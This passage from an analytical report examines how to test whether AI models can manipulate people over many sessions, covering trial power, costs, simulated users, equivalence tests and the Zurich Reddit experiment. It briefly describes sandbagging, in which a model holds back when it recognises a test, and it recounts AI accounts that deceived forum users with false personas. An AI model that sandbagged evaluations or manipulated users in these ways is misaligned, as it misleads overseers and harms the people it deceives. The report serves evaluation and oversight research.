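*n*/(1 − *c*²)

people and no simulation. The table applies this to a trial with 200 people.

| Correlation (*c*) | Equivalent number of people, without weighting | Equivalent number of people, with the best weight |
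|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.46 | 185 | 254 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

If a simulation's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with people's real responses, using them improves precision as much as recruiting 10% more people. A correlation of 0.7 is equivalent to about doubling the sample. The best correlation in the study by Shen and colleagues was 0.46, and the models in that study could read the real conversation. A simulated twin that has to produce its own conversation would probably do worse. Researchers would also normally adjust for each person's initial rating, so the simulation helps only if it predicts something that the initial rating doesn't.

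Reusing a correction from an earlier trial would be cheaper. Zerhoudi tried something similar, measuring the simulators' average error on each survey question in seven countries and subtracting it from their estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. But when Zerhoudi applied corrections from unrelated questions, the error typically rose to 24.6 points. A correction from a one-session experiment on public policy could likewise make simulated results for a month-long trial on savings less accurate.

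### What a correction over many sessions needs

A month-long simulation needs human data from people who went through the whole month. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Kalla could supply some of these data. Researchers would have to build each twin only from information collected before the first session, since anything the person revealed later could give away the outcome.

Researchers would also need to measure people and twins at the same points during the month, including just before some sessions to see how much the previous session's effect had faded. The correction on day 30 may be quite different from the one on day 1, as it is for simulated user B. A person who gives 20 ratings still counts as one matched case when they calculate the uncertainty, because those ratings aren't independent.

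Two comparisons would help to locate the error. Researchers could give the twin the person's real conversations up to day 10 and see how well it predicts day 11. They could also run the twin from day 1 without the real conversations. If the twin does well in the first comparison but badly in the second, small errors are accumulating, and a better rule for carrying beliefs and trust between sessions might help. If it does badly in both, it doesn't react realistically even to a single session.

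People who drop out complicate the correction because they have no final rating to compare with their simulated twin's. Researchers could reduce this problem by paying people to complete the last survey even if they have stopped using the assistant. They would also need to let the simulated users quit, and check that they do so about as often as people do and for similar reasons.

The correction applies to the model that people talked to in the trial. A newer model might use tactics that the earlier one did not use, and the twins could overreact to those tactics as Moore and colleagues' prompted users did to repetition. To use the method for each new model, a developer would therefore need a fresh group of people to talk to that model for the full month.

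## What does each method cost, and how small an effect can it detect?

A developer that corrects its simulations with human data for every new model has to pay people to talk to each model for a month. The cost depends mostly on how small an effect the developer wants to detect.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the savings trial has *n* people in each of its two groups. Measured in SD, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/*n*). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if the assistant had no effect. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would miss it through bad luck. Most researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors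 below the truth only 20% of the time, so the true effect *d* has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. That gives

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and therefore *n* = 2 × 2.8²/*d*², or about 15.7/*d*²

people per group. An effect of 0.36 SD, the size Kalla found for one open conversation, needs about 120 people per group. An effect of 0.034 SD, Kalla's estimate for eight weeks of covert argument, needs about 13,600. The covert effect is roughly a tenth as large, so it takes roughly a hundred times as many people to detect.

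Measuring people's views before the trial greatly reduces the number of people needed. If the initial ratings explain 70% of the variation in the final ones, only 30% is left as noise, and the trial for the smaller effect needs about 4,100 people per group. The 70% figure is realistic for settled political opinions but probably too optimistic for the savings example, because someone who has never heard of the fund has no firm opinion to measure on day 1.

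Assuming equal groups and no dropout, Kalla's trial had about 1,053 people per group. It could reliably detect effects as small as 0.12 SD, or 0.07 SD with a baseline as good as the one above. If the true effect of covert argument is 0.034 SD, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only 12% of the time without the baseline and 30% with it.

Asking the same people repeatedly has limited benefit, because each person's ratings tend to be similar. If any two of a person's ratings have a correlation of 0.6, averaging 20 ratings removes only 38% of the variance, so the trial still needs 62% as many people as it would with one rating each. Showing that an effect grew is even harder. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the gap in separation distress between warm and cold versions averaged 6 points but widened by less than 3. Other things being equal, detecting an effect half as large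 takes four times as many people.

If the topic comes up for only a quarter of the participants, the average effect is a quarter as large, so the trial needs 16 times as many people. The average effect also shrinks if the model sometimes refuses to manipulate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that, in a check of its 60 policy positions before the experiment, GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for a flat tax in 5 of 10 runs.

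For relationship-building, the natural outcome is whether people do what the assistant asks. Suppose 10% of people with a businesslike assistant would move their money, and 15% of those with a friendly one. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the trial needs

2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.05²

or about 680 people per group. Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting trial had 22 people in total.

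### What attrition adds

If people drop out at the same rate in both groups and for unrelated reasons, researchers can make up for the losses by recruiting more people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the end. At that rate, a trial that needs 4,100 people per group at the end would have to start with about 4,500. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) lost a larger share of participants in less time. In their experiment on election misinformation, 5,432 US voters took part in the first wave and 4,385 in the second, one to three weeks later. At that rate, a trial with the same target would have to start with about 5,100 per group. In Talk2AI, 29% of those who registered ended up in the dataset, which would raise the starting number to about 14,000 per group.

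Recruiting more people doesn't help if the manipulation drives some of them away. Suppose 90% of the control group finish but only 85% of the hidden-goal group do, because its assistant's hints annoy people. About one in 18 of the control participants who finished would then have quit if they had been given the hidden-goal assistant. A fair comparison would leave them out, but researchers can't tell who they are.

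Leaving those people out would lower the control group's average by about 0.12 SD if they gave its highest ratings, and raise it by the same amount if they gave its lowest. This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that the hidden goal only makes people leave, never stay. However large the sample, a 5-point difference in dropout could therefore shift the estimate by up to about 0.12 SD in either direction, more than three times the covert effect in Kalla's trial.

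### Paying people to talk to an AI

Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour. For 2,000 people who each have 20 sessions of 10 minutes, that comes to

2,000 × 20 × ⅙ hour × £12 = £80,000

or £40 per person. The figure leaves out the surveys, the bonuses for completed weeks, the recruitment platform's fees, the computing and the staff. The table shows the pay for trials of different sizes at that rate.

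| Effect to detect | People per group | People per group with a baseline that explains 70% | Pay for both groups, with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 | 36 | £2,900 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 118 | £9,400 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 471 | £38,000 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 4,100 | £330,000 |

A leading AI developer could afford even the largest of these trials, but few university departments could. That trial would also need its 8,200 participants to take part every weekday for a month.

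A single session is much cheaper. In Kirk and colleagues' one-session study, each person spent 30 to 40 minutes, including the surveys, which costs £6 to £8 per person. For £80,000, researchers could pay at least 10,000 people for one session and detect an effect less than half the size of the smallest they could detect with 2,000 people over a month. This may be partly why so many studies stop after one conversation.

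Comparing the AI with human persuaders would add a lot to the cost of a trial. Hackenburg and colleagues could collect data only in set four-hour windows, when their debaters and canvassers were online at the same time as the participants. Researchers would need another 3,300 hours of skilled work, scheduled every day for a month, to give 1,000 people a human partner for 20 ten-minute sessions.

### Panels and simulated users

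A survey panel is cheaper than a trial because its members use the AI in their own time, which researchers don't pay for. Paying 2,000 people the same £12 an hour to answer four 15-minute surveys over a year would cost £24,000. But fewer than half of the people in Folk and Dunn's year-long study answered all four surveys, so researchers who want 2,000 complete records might have to start with about 4,400 people.

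Usage logs already exist, but analysing them costs money. Developers usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT involved about 36 million automated classifications. If each one meant reading 1,000 tokens at $5 per million, the total would be $180,000, or $18,000 with a smaller model at a tenth of the price. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real cost was presumably lower.

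With a panel of 2,000 people, researchers can detect a correlation of about 0.06 between chatbot use and loneliness. But heavy users differ from everyone else, and a larger panel doesn't remove those differences. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning two versions of its assistant to users who had opted in. With a million users, it could detect an average effect of about 0.006 SD, far smaller than any trial with paid volunteers could detect.

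To estimate the price of a simulated month, take a session of six turns, the median in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, in which the assistant writes about 1,200 words. Before each message, the model that writes it has to reread its instructions, its memory and the conversation so far. Further calls update the simulated user's state, store the memories and judge the transcript. All this might come to 50,000 tokens read and 4,000 written per session. If writing costs $25 per million tokens, 20 sessions cost

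20 × (0.05 × $5 + 0.004 × $25) = $7

and 2,000 simulated users cost $14,000. These prices are only illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the models reason at length before each message and write ten times as much, a simulated month costs $25, which is no longer negligible next to £40 for a person.

Simulations are more convenient than these figures indicate, because researchers don't have to recruit users or keep them from quitting. But to estimate an effect on people, researchers still have to pay for a human trial to correct the simulator's bias.

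### Calendar time

Kirk and colleagues ran their three experiments between 4 April and 25 June 2025, which is quick for this kind of research. A whole project takes longer because it also needs ethical approval, a pilot study, analysis and preferably a follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues conducted their longest follow-up a median of ten months after the conversations.

AI models may be replaced before the results of a long trial are published. Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation in late 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in 2026. An eight-week trial, a follow-up survey a month later and three months of writing up would take about six months, and by then most users could easily have stopped using the model tested. A developer that held back each new model for a month-long trial and a one-month follow-up would delay every release by at least two months.

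If a company updates or withdraws a commercial model during a trial, participants no longer get the treatment they were assigned. Researchers can avoid this by using a model with public weights, as Kirk and colleagues did, but these models are usually weaker than the best available.

Simulation is the only method that fits easily between the end of training and release, because thousands of simulated users can go through months of simulated contact in parallel.

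### When nobody in the trial is harmed

The discussion so far covers how small an average effect a study can detect, but a manipulative AI might seriously harm a few people and leave almost everyone else unaffected.

If a trial follows *n* people and none of them comes to serious harm, the highest true rate of harm still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/*n*. At a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 2,000 people the limit is 0.15%, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users.

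In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could press a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. With 1,996 people, the absence of harm reports is compatible with a true reporting rate of up to 0.15% over the month. Only about 800 of them had one of the warm versions, so for those versions the limit is nearly 0.4%. These limits apply only to reported harm, and a person who is becoming dependent on an AI may be the least likely to report it.

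The *n* in this rule is the number of people, not of sessions. Twenty harmless sessions with one sceptical person reveal little about how a lonelier person would react. The same limit applies to simulations. Min and colleagues built all 14,256 of their simulations from the histories of 22 donors. Even if each simulation copied its donor perfectly, seeing no harm in any of them would be compatible with a harm rate of about 13% among people like those donors.

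Researchers would need 30,000 participants, paid £1.2 million in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. One case wouldn't show that the AI was responsible, because people also lose their savings or fall out with their families for other reasons. If one person in 1,000 has such a crisis in an ordinary month and the AI doubles the rate, a trial needs about 23,500 people per group to detect the difference. In practice, researchers have to look for rare harm in product logs, incident reports and clinics.

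### What ethical limits do to the results

Ethical rules also have a cost in accuracy. Most of them make manipulation look weaker than it is, though not all.

Researchers tend to exclude the most vulnerable people from trials. Suppose the savings assistant moves most people by 0.05 SD and the vulnerable one in 20 by 0.25 SD. The average effect is 0.06 SD, but a trial that excludes the vulnerable people finds 0.05. That estimate is only slightly too low, but the trial has no data on the group that most needs protection. Kirk and colleagues recruited UK adults to match the population in age, gender and race, and they point out that vulnerable users may still be harmed in ways that a study of the general population doesn't reveal.

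A short trial underestimates effects that build up, such as trust that takes three months to form, and can overestimate effects that wear off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, the warm versions lost much of their initial appeal.

Trials that use harmless requests probably make people look too compliant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants were only choosing a book. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the AI talked with participants every week about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the team is leaving those results for a separate paper. Roughly 800 people had a warm version of the AI and 800 a cold one, enough to detect an effect of warmth on donations of about 0.14 SD from a single week. Still, someone who gives away £2 because a friendly chatbot suggested it might stop and think before transferring £20,000. Ethical limits bias results in the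 other direction, because they stop the AI from using threats, blackmail or ruinous lies, which a real manipulator might use.

Asking for consent can put people on their guard and lower the measured effect, but the evidence suggests that the loss is usually tolerable. In *Just the Facts*, the estimated probability that the AI kept at least half of its usual effect after a warning was 97% or more. In the book study, telling people that the chatbot would promote some products and labelling those products "Sponsored" reduced the share who chose one from about 61% to 55.5%, which was not a significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced the share much further, to 40.7%. However, disclosure did reduce persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

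Monitoring could increase or reduce the measured effect. People who know that researchers may read their conversations might reveal less, which leaves a manipulator with less to exploit. They might also trust the assistant more because they assume a university has checked it. The weekly debriefs in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which gave participants educational resources, may have made some of them think harder about how they were using the AI.

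Debriefing at the end doesn't affect earlier measurements, but it can undo the effect that a follow-up would measure. Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs that their AI had caused, so a survey a month later can't show how long the original effect would have lasted. To measure that, researchers would have to leave people misled for the month. This is hard to defend with a conspiracy theory, though it might be acceptable with a preference for one fictitious fund over another.

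### The experiment without consent

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided several of these biases by not telling anyone that an experiment was under way. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users held real opinions and thought they were talking to other people.

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model ranked them in a tournament, and the winner appeared on the forum after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their earlier posts. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed minds on the forum.

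The accounts also used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among their personas. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 comments in the public archive claimed some personal identity or experience. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the models' instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and added that there was no need to worry about ethics.

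The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum's moderators said in an announcement, preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that the researchers had permission to test arguments based on values but switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

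The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before future experiments. It also judged that the risks were minimal and the findings important enough to publish, but the researchers decided not to publish them.

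The researchers defended the study by saying that the subject mattered, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that research participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of even low risks. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anybody.

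Consent doesn't have to reveal everything, which weakens the defence. Researchers could invite people to a forum and tell them that some accounts belong to AIs with undisclosed aims, but not which ones. If a warning leaves most of the effect intact, as it seems to have done in *Just the Facts*, the study would be somewhat less realistic but still give a usable estimate.

The secrecy also didn't produce a test of manipulation over time. The archived comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts rarely posted twice in the same one, and nobody could build a relationship with them. Users could publicly credit a comment with changing their view, but that doesn't show whether the change lasted. The archive doesn't record which model or strategy produced each comment, so other researchers can study the tactics but can't compare how well they worked.

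### The three methods compared

The figures below use the assumptions above, with 2,000 real or simulated users in each case. The costs exclude staff.

| | Repeated-contact trial | Product-user panel | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £80,000 in pay for 20 ten-minute sessions | £24,000 in pay for four 15-minute surveys | About $14,000 for 20 sessions, at illustrative prices |
| Time | One or two months of contact, plus preparation and follow-up | Several months to a year or more | Hours or days |
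| What researchers randomise | The version of the AI | Usually nothing, unless the company runs an experiment | The version of the AI |
| Smallest detectable effect | 0.13 SD, or 0.07 SD with a good baseline | A correlation of 0.06, which may not be an effect of the AI | Very small for simulated users; for people, it depends on the human data used to correct the simulation |
| Main source of error | Attrition, and conditions milder than real manipulation | Differences between heavy users and everyone else | Simulated users who don't react as people do |
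| Relationship-building | Can show that the AI caused attachment and, if the trial ends with a request, whether people comply | Can show strong attachment in real life, but rarely its cause | Can show how the AI tries to gain trust, but not whether people would give it |
| Gradual steering | Can show it if the AI has a known goal and researchers measure beliefs repeatedly | Can show beliefs drifting, but there is usually no known goal to compare them with | Can show the AI's tactics from session to session, but the size of the drift depends on the update rule |

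## Can the results support a claim that a model is unable to manipulate people over time?

Suppose a developer tests its new model in the month-long savings trial, finds no significant difference between the groups and announces that the model is unable to manipulate people over time. The developer needs six premises to infer this from the result.

1. The tested model tried as hard as someone misusing it could make it try.
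2. The study lasted as long as real manipulation would.
3. The participants resembled the people at risk.
4. The outcome that researchers measured stood for the harm.
5. The study would have detected an effect large enough to be dangerous.
6. People will use the model in ways that resemble the test.

The claim fails if any of these is false. A reviewer who was 90% sure of each, on independent grounds, would be only 53% sure (0.9⁶) that all six are true.

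### What each method can contribute

Simulations provide the best evidence about what a model can do when someone works to draw out its capabilities, since researchers can cheaply try thousands of instructions, memory systems and retrained versions of the model. Liu and colleagues' small model, trained on simulated users, won full agreement twice as often as the best model without that training. Results also depend on a model's settings. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade users on the most harmful topics about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. A developer that tested only the high setting would have underestimated what a malicious user could get the model to do. Google acknowledges in its framework that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing them.

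A model may also deliberately hold back if it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers this problem in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy that persuades simulated users may have little effect on real ones, so even a very large search doesn't guarantee that the model tried the approach that would work best on people.

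Only a trial can directly show how an effect on people develops, and only for as long as it runs. If the gap between the groups levelled off in the second week, it probably wouldn't have grown much by the third month. But if the gap was growing by 0.01 SD a week, a four-week trial would find only 0.04 SD, which is hard to distinguish from noise, while a year of the same growth would produce 0.52 SD. The alternatives for studying a whole year are a panel of product users, in which the AI has no known goal, or a simulation, whose results depend on the rule used to update the simulated users.

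Panels are the best way to reach the people at risk, but they can only show who is vulnerable, not what the model could do to them. Simulations can include any number of lonely or confused personas, but real people in that state may not react the same way.

Ethics limits trials to mild outcomes, which helps an inability claim in one respect, because someone who won't sign a petition for an assistant probably won't hand over their savings for it either. But this argument assumes the same tactics and the same subject. A real manipulator could invent an emergency, which a trial can't do. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, summarises Akbulut and colleagues' nine experiments for Google DeepMind and concludes that success in one domain didn't predict success in another. A model's failure to sell food supplements is therefore poor evidence that it would fail to sell an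 investment fund.

None of the methods can test how a model will later be changed or used. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced a successor to Gemini 3 Pro three months after Google's safety report on the original, so a finding about one version can soon be out of date. Even without a new release, someone may connect the model to a better memory system or give it a voice, and anyone can retrain it if its weights are public. Monitoring can reveal such changes, but only after people have been exposed to them.

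### Showing that an effect is small

The remaining premise is that the study would have detected a dangerous effect. This premise is the easiest for developers to check with statistics, but a finding of "no significant effect" doesn't establish it.

In Google's test, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour significantly more than flashcards did on most measures, but it didn't differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds on one measure, which they call "sentiment flip", more than doubled between the two models. The error bars were too wide to distinguish a doubling from no change.

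To take an invented example of how this can happen, suppose 8 of 200 people switch sides after talking to the old model, and 16 of 200 after talking to the new one. The odds rise from 8:192 to 16:184, a ratio of about 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.0. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the new model could still have multiplied the odds by five. Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely the more effective persuader. That's a fair reading of the best estimate, although a doubling with a confidence interval that wide could easily be luck.

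An equivalence test assumes that the effect is too large unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, researchers fix the largest effect they will tolerate. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, but only the upper one matters for an inability claim. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test. The table applies a limit of 0.1 SD to four hypothetical trials.

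| People per group | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Significant effect? | Passes the 0.1 SD limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 SD | −0.28 to 0.28 | No | No |
| 4,000 | 0.00 SD | −0.04 to 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 0.05 SD | 0.01 to 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 | 0.12 SD | 0.08 to 0.16 | Yes | No |

The small trial in the top row can't support the claim, even though it detected no manipulation. The third trial did detect manipulation, but it can support the claim if 0.1 SD really is harmless. The rough interval calculated earlier for Kalla's covert chatbot reached 0.12 SD, so that result would pass a limit of 0.15 SD but fail one of 0.1 SD.

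The number of people needed depends on how far the true effect *d* lies below the limit Δ. For an 80% chance of passing, each group needs about

15.7/(Δ − *d*)²

people. With a limit of 0.1 SD, that is 1,570 if the model has no effect at all, 6,280 if its true effect is 0.05 SD and about 39,000 if it is 0.08. A developer whose model is only just safe enough will find this very hard to prove.

Testing several topics makes passing even harder. A model has to pass on every outcome, because one that is harmless when discussing supplements could still be harmful when discussing investments. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing on each of ten independent outcomes, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. To raise that to 80%, the trial would need about twice as many people. A 5-point difference in dropout between the groups can also invalidate the test, because it can shift the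 estimate by more than the 0.1 SD margin.

Researchers have to derive the limit from an argument about harm and publish it before they see the data. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose a limit they already know the model stays under. Google's manipulation threshold doesn't set a numerical limit of this kind. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro's results "did not near alert thresholds", which are set to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold. It doesn't give figures for the alert thresholds either, so outsiders can't tell how far below them the results were.

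Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a gradual increase in manipulation. Suppose each of five new models is 0.05 SD more manipulative than the last, and the developer tests each against the previous one with 400 people per group. There is a 57% chance that none of the five comparisons shows a significant increase, even though the total increase is 0.25 SD. Comparing each model with something that stays the same, such as Google's flashcards, avoids this.

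### A condition known to work

A badly run trial can also pass an equivalence test. If participants hardly read what the assistant wrote, or researchers asked them about the wrong fund, the measured effect would be close to zero and the interval could be narrow. To guard against this, researchers need a positive control, a group that gets a treatment already known to work. If the study doesn't detect that treatment's effect, its failure to detect manipulation is not evidence that the model can't manipulate people.

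Kalla's open conversation served this purpose. Google's flashcard comparison partly served it too. The study detected a difference between a chatbot and flashcards, so it could detect at least some differences.

Both of these controls have much larger and faster effects than the one researchers would be looking for in a month-long trial. If a study can detect a shift of 0.36 SD straight after a conversation, that doesn't show that it could detect a shift of 0.05 SD that had built up over weeks. Researchers could instead hold the open conversation in the first week and measure its effect at the end of the month, when much of it should have faded, but this would still only test whether the study can detect the fading effect of a single conversation. Nobody has yet demonstrated a method of slow manipulation that reliably works in a trial, so there is no ideal positive control for it. An assistant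 that openly argues for its position every week might come closest.

The same idea applies to the model's effort. Developers could train a copy of a persuasive model to argue badly unless it receives a password, then ask the testing team to restore its ability without the password. If the team can't do this, it shouldn't be confident that its tests of the real model measured its full ability to persuade.

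### A small shift in millions of people, or a large one in one person

How small an effect a study has to rule out depends on who might use the model and for what. Consider someone who wants to swing a national vote. In an electorate of 50 million, a shift of 0.2 percentage points is 100,000 votes. To detect a shift that small on an evenly split yes-or-no question, a trial would need about

2.8² × (0.25 + 0.25)/0.002²

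or 980,000 people per group. No paid trial comes near this, so for the mass threat a developer can't show that the effect is small enough. It would have to argue instead that nobody could get enough voters to talk to the model, or that the company would notice a campaign on that scale.

The average effect on a population is nearly irrelevant when someone wants one engineer at a power company to reveal a password, or one official to approve a contract. If a month with the model moved one person in 1,000 by 3 SD and nobody else, the average would be 0.003 SD, and a trial would detect no effect.

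An attacker would also choose targets deliberately, looking for an engineer in debt or an official with a grievance, and would adapt the approach to what they could learn about that person. They can try many people and need only one success. At a success rate of 0.15%, which a trial of 2,000 people can't rule out, an attacker who tries 100 engineers has a 14% chance of at least one success. This assumes that engineers are no easier to sway than the participants and that the attacker tries no harder than the researchers did.

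Officials and engineers are in some ways harder to manipulate than the public, because they may have training in spotting fraud and they have colleagues. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, far fewer people went along with a wrong majority when even one other person dissented. Needing a colleague's signature may protect an engineer in a similar way, whatever the assistant has persuaded them of. But an engineer may work with an AI for several hours a day, whereas participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had 5 to 10 minutes.

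Researchers would have to study people in such jobs to learn about this threat. They could ask 40 engineers to work with an assistant on a practice system for a month, and give the assistant the hidden goal of getting them to approve a planted flaw. If the assistant persuaded several engineers to approve it, that would be strong evidence against an inability claim. If it persuaded none, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Small studies of specialists can therefore refute the claim much more easily than they can support it.

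### What developers and regulators do now

Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro gave each participant one conversation, as did the nine experiments that King describes as the foundation for Google's model tests. Each simulated user in Google's propensity test made a single decision. None of these tests spans several sessions, even though Google's threshold isn't limited to a single conversation. King lists some planned extensions, including audio, video, AI agents and deeply held personal beliefs, but not longer contact. King also cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

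Google also had outsiders test Gemini 3 Pro with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy. These testers found a low rate of overtly harmful replies, whereas Kowal and colleagues found that the model would argue for almost anything when told to persuade. Both results can probably be true, since the model's replies depend heavily on what a prompt asks for. Neither study measured whether the model changed anyone's mind.

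xAI classes manipulation as a "dual-use" capability, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. For OpenAI and Anthropic, outside tests provide some evidence, but most of it concerns willingness. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused almost all of the most harmful requests but complied in 80% to 85% of cases on conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Even a perfect record of refusals wouldn't support an inability claim, and Chen, Kalla and Le found Claude models the most persuasive of those they tested.

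Google's decision rule is sounder than its manipulation test. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards as though it had. It initially did this for weapons risks with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, then decided after further analysis that the model was below the threshold. If Google applied the rule strictly to manipulation over months, it would be hard to rule out that a model had reached the threshold using only data from single conversations. But Google makes that judgement itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's current edition, criticises this reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

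The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. The definition covers both threats described above, since it refers to "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and it specifically mentions interactions with several turns.

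Several of the code's requirements correspond to the six premises. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. Their evaluations must have external validity, meaning the results carry over outside the test. Signatories must define measurable risk levels and leave a safety margin for weak tests and later improvements. They must report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold.

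The code doesn't require a study over several sessions, and its guidance on time may discourage one. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the conversations alone took 20 weekdays. A developer could take longer, but one that allowed only the minimum would not have time for a month-long trial.

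Signatories must also involve qualified independent evaluators, except if they search for evaluators and can't find any, or if the model is similar to one already assessed as safe. The first exception could matter for manipulation over time, because few people have run studies of it.

### A test in three stages

A developer could combine the methods to offset the weaknesses of each. It would use simulated users to search for promising strategies, test the best ones on people in a repeated-contact trial, and then monitor real use after release.

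In the simulation, the tested model would try to manipulate simulated users over many simulated months, with different instructions, memory systems and amounts of retraining. Success would mean the developer needs to test further, but it wouldn't refute the inability claim on its own, because simulated users can be too easy to persuade. Failure is informative only if it doesn't depend on how the user reacts. If the model keeps forgetting its goal or reveals it in the first week, even with the best memory system and instructions available, it probably couldn't carry out a month-long plan on a person either. If the model plans well but the simulated user isn't swayed, the simulated user may be the reason it failed.

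The search can also pick the wrong strategy. Suppose the model has 50 strategies whose true effects on people average 0.05 SD, with a spread of 0.05 SD. The best of the 50 would typically have an effect of about 0.16 SD. But if the simulator's ranking has a correlation of only 0.4 with the true ranking, the strategy it puts first would have a true effect of about 0.095 SD on average. If the tolerable limit were 0.15 SD, the model would usually pass a large enough trial of that strategy, even though a more dangerous one existed. Testing the top five strategies would reduce this risk, as would adding strategies from people who know how fraudsters work.

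The repeated-contact trial would then assign people to the chosen strategies, an ordinary assistant, a single-session version or the positive control. If the whole confidence interval lies above the limit, the claim is false. If the interval includes the limit, the claim is unsupported, which should have the same consequence for a release decision. The claim is also unsupported if the positive control doesn't work, if the effect is still growing on the last day, or if more people quit the manipulative versions and reasonable assumptions about those who quit would push the result over the limit.

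Monitoring after release would look for signs that someone has got the model to manipulate people after the trial failed to do so. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the EU's AI Office and the code's signatories discussed in July 2026 how information from real-world use could complement tests done before release. The European Commission's text of the code suggests incident reports, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-protecting analysis of logs, among other methods. It also requires developers to give some outside evaluators access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that the search for better strategies can continue. A confirmed series of cases in which the model persuaded people to hand over their savings over several weeks would disprove the claim, however good the trial had been.

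Finding no manipulation through monitoring is weak evidence unless the developer knows how much the system misses. To estimate this, the developer could mix 200 staged month-long manipulations into the logs and count how many the system flags. If it flags 60 (30%), finding no real cases among a million users is compatible with up to about 10 cases, rather than the 3 that a perfect system would allow. This assumes real manipulation is as easy to detect as staged manipulation. Monitoring also can't cover people who run a model with public weights on their own computers, or an attacker who spreads one victim's conversations over several accounts.

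### Whether to rely on the claim

There is a reasonable case for accepting a model that passes all three stages. Every safety test is incomplete, and this one would cover much more than a single conversation with each participant. Kalla's findings also suggest that covert influence over weeks can be weak in ordinary use. Manipulation over months is slow, so monitoring is more likely to catch it in time than it would be to catch a cyberattack. Developers would also have little reason to collect evidence if they had to treat every model as a dangerous manipulator regardless of the results.

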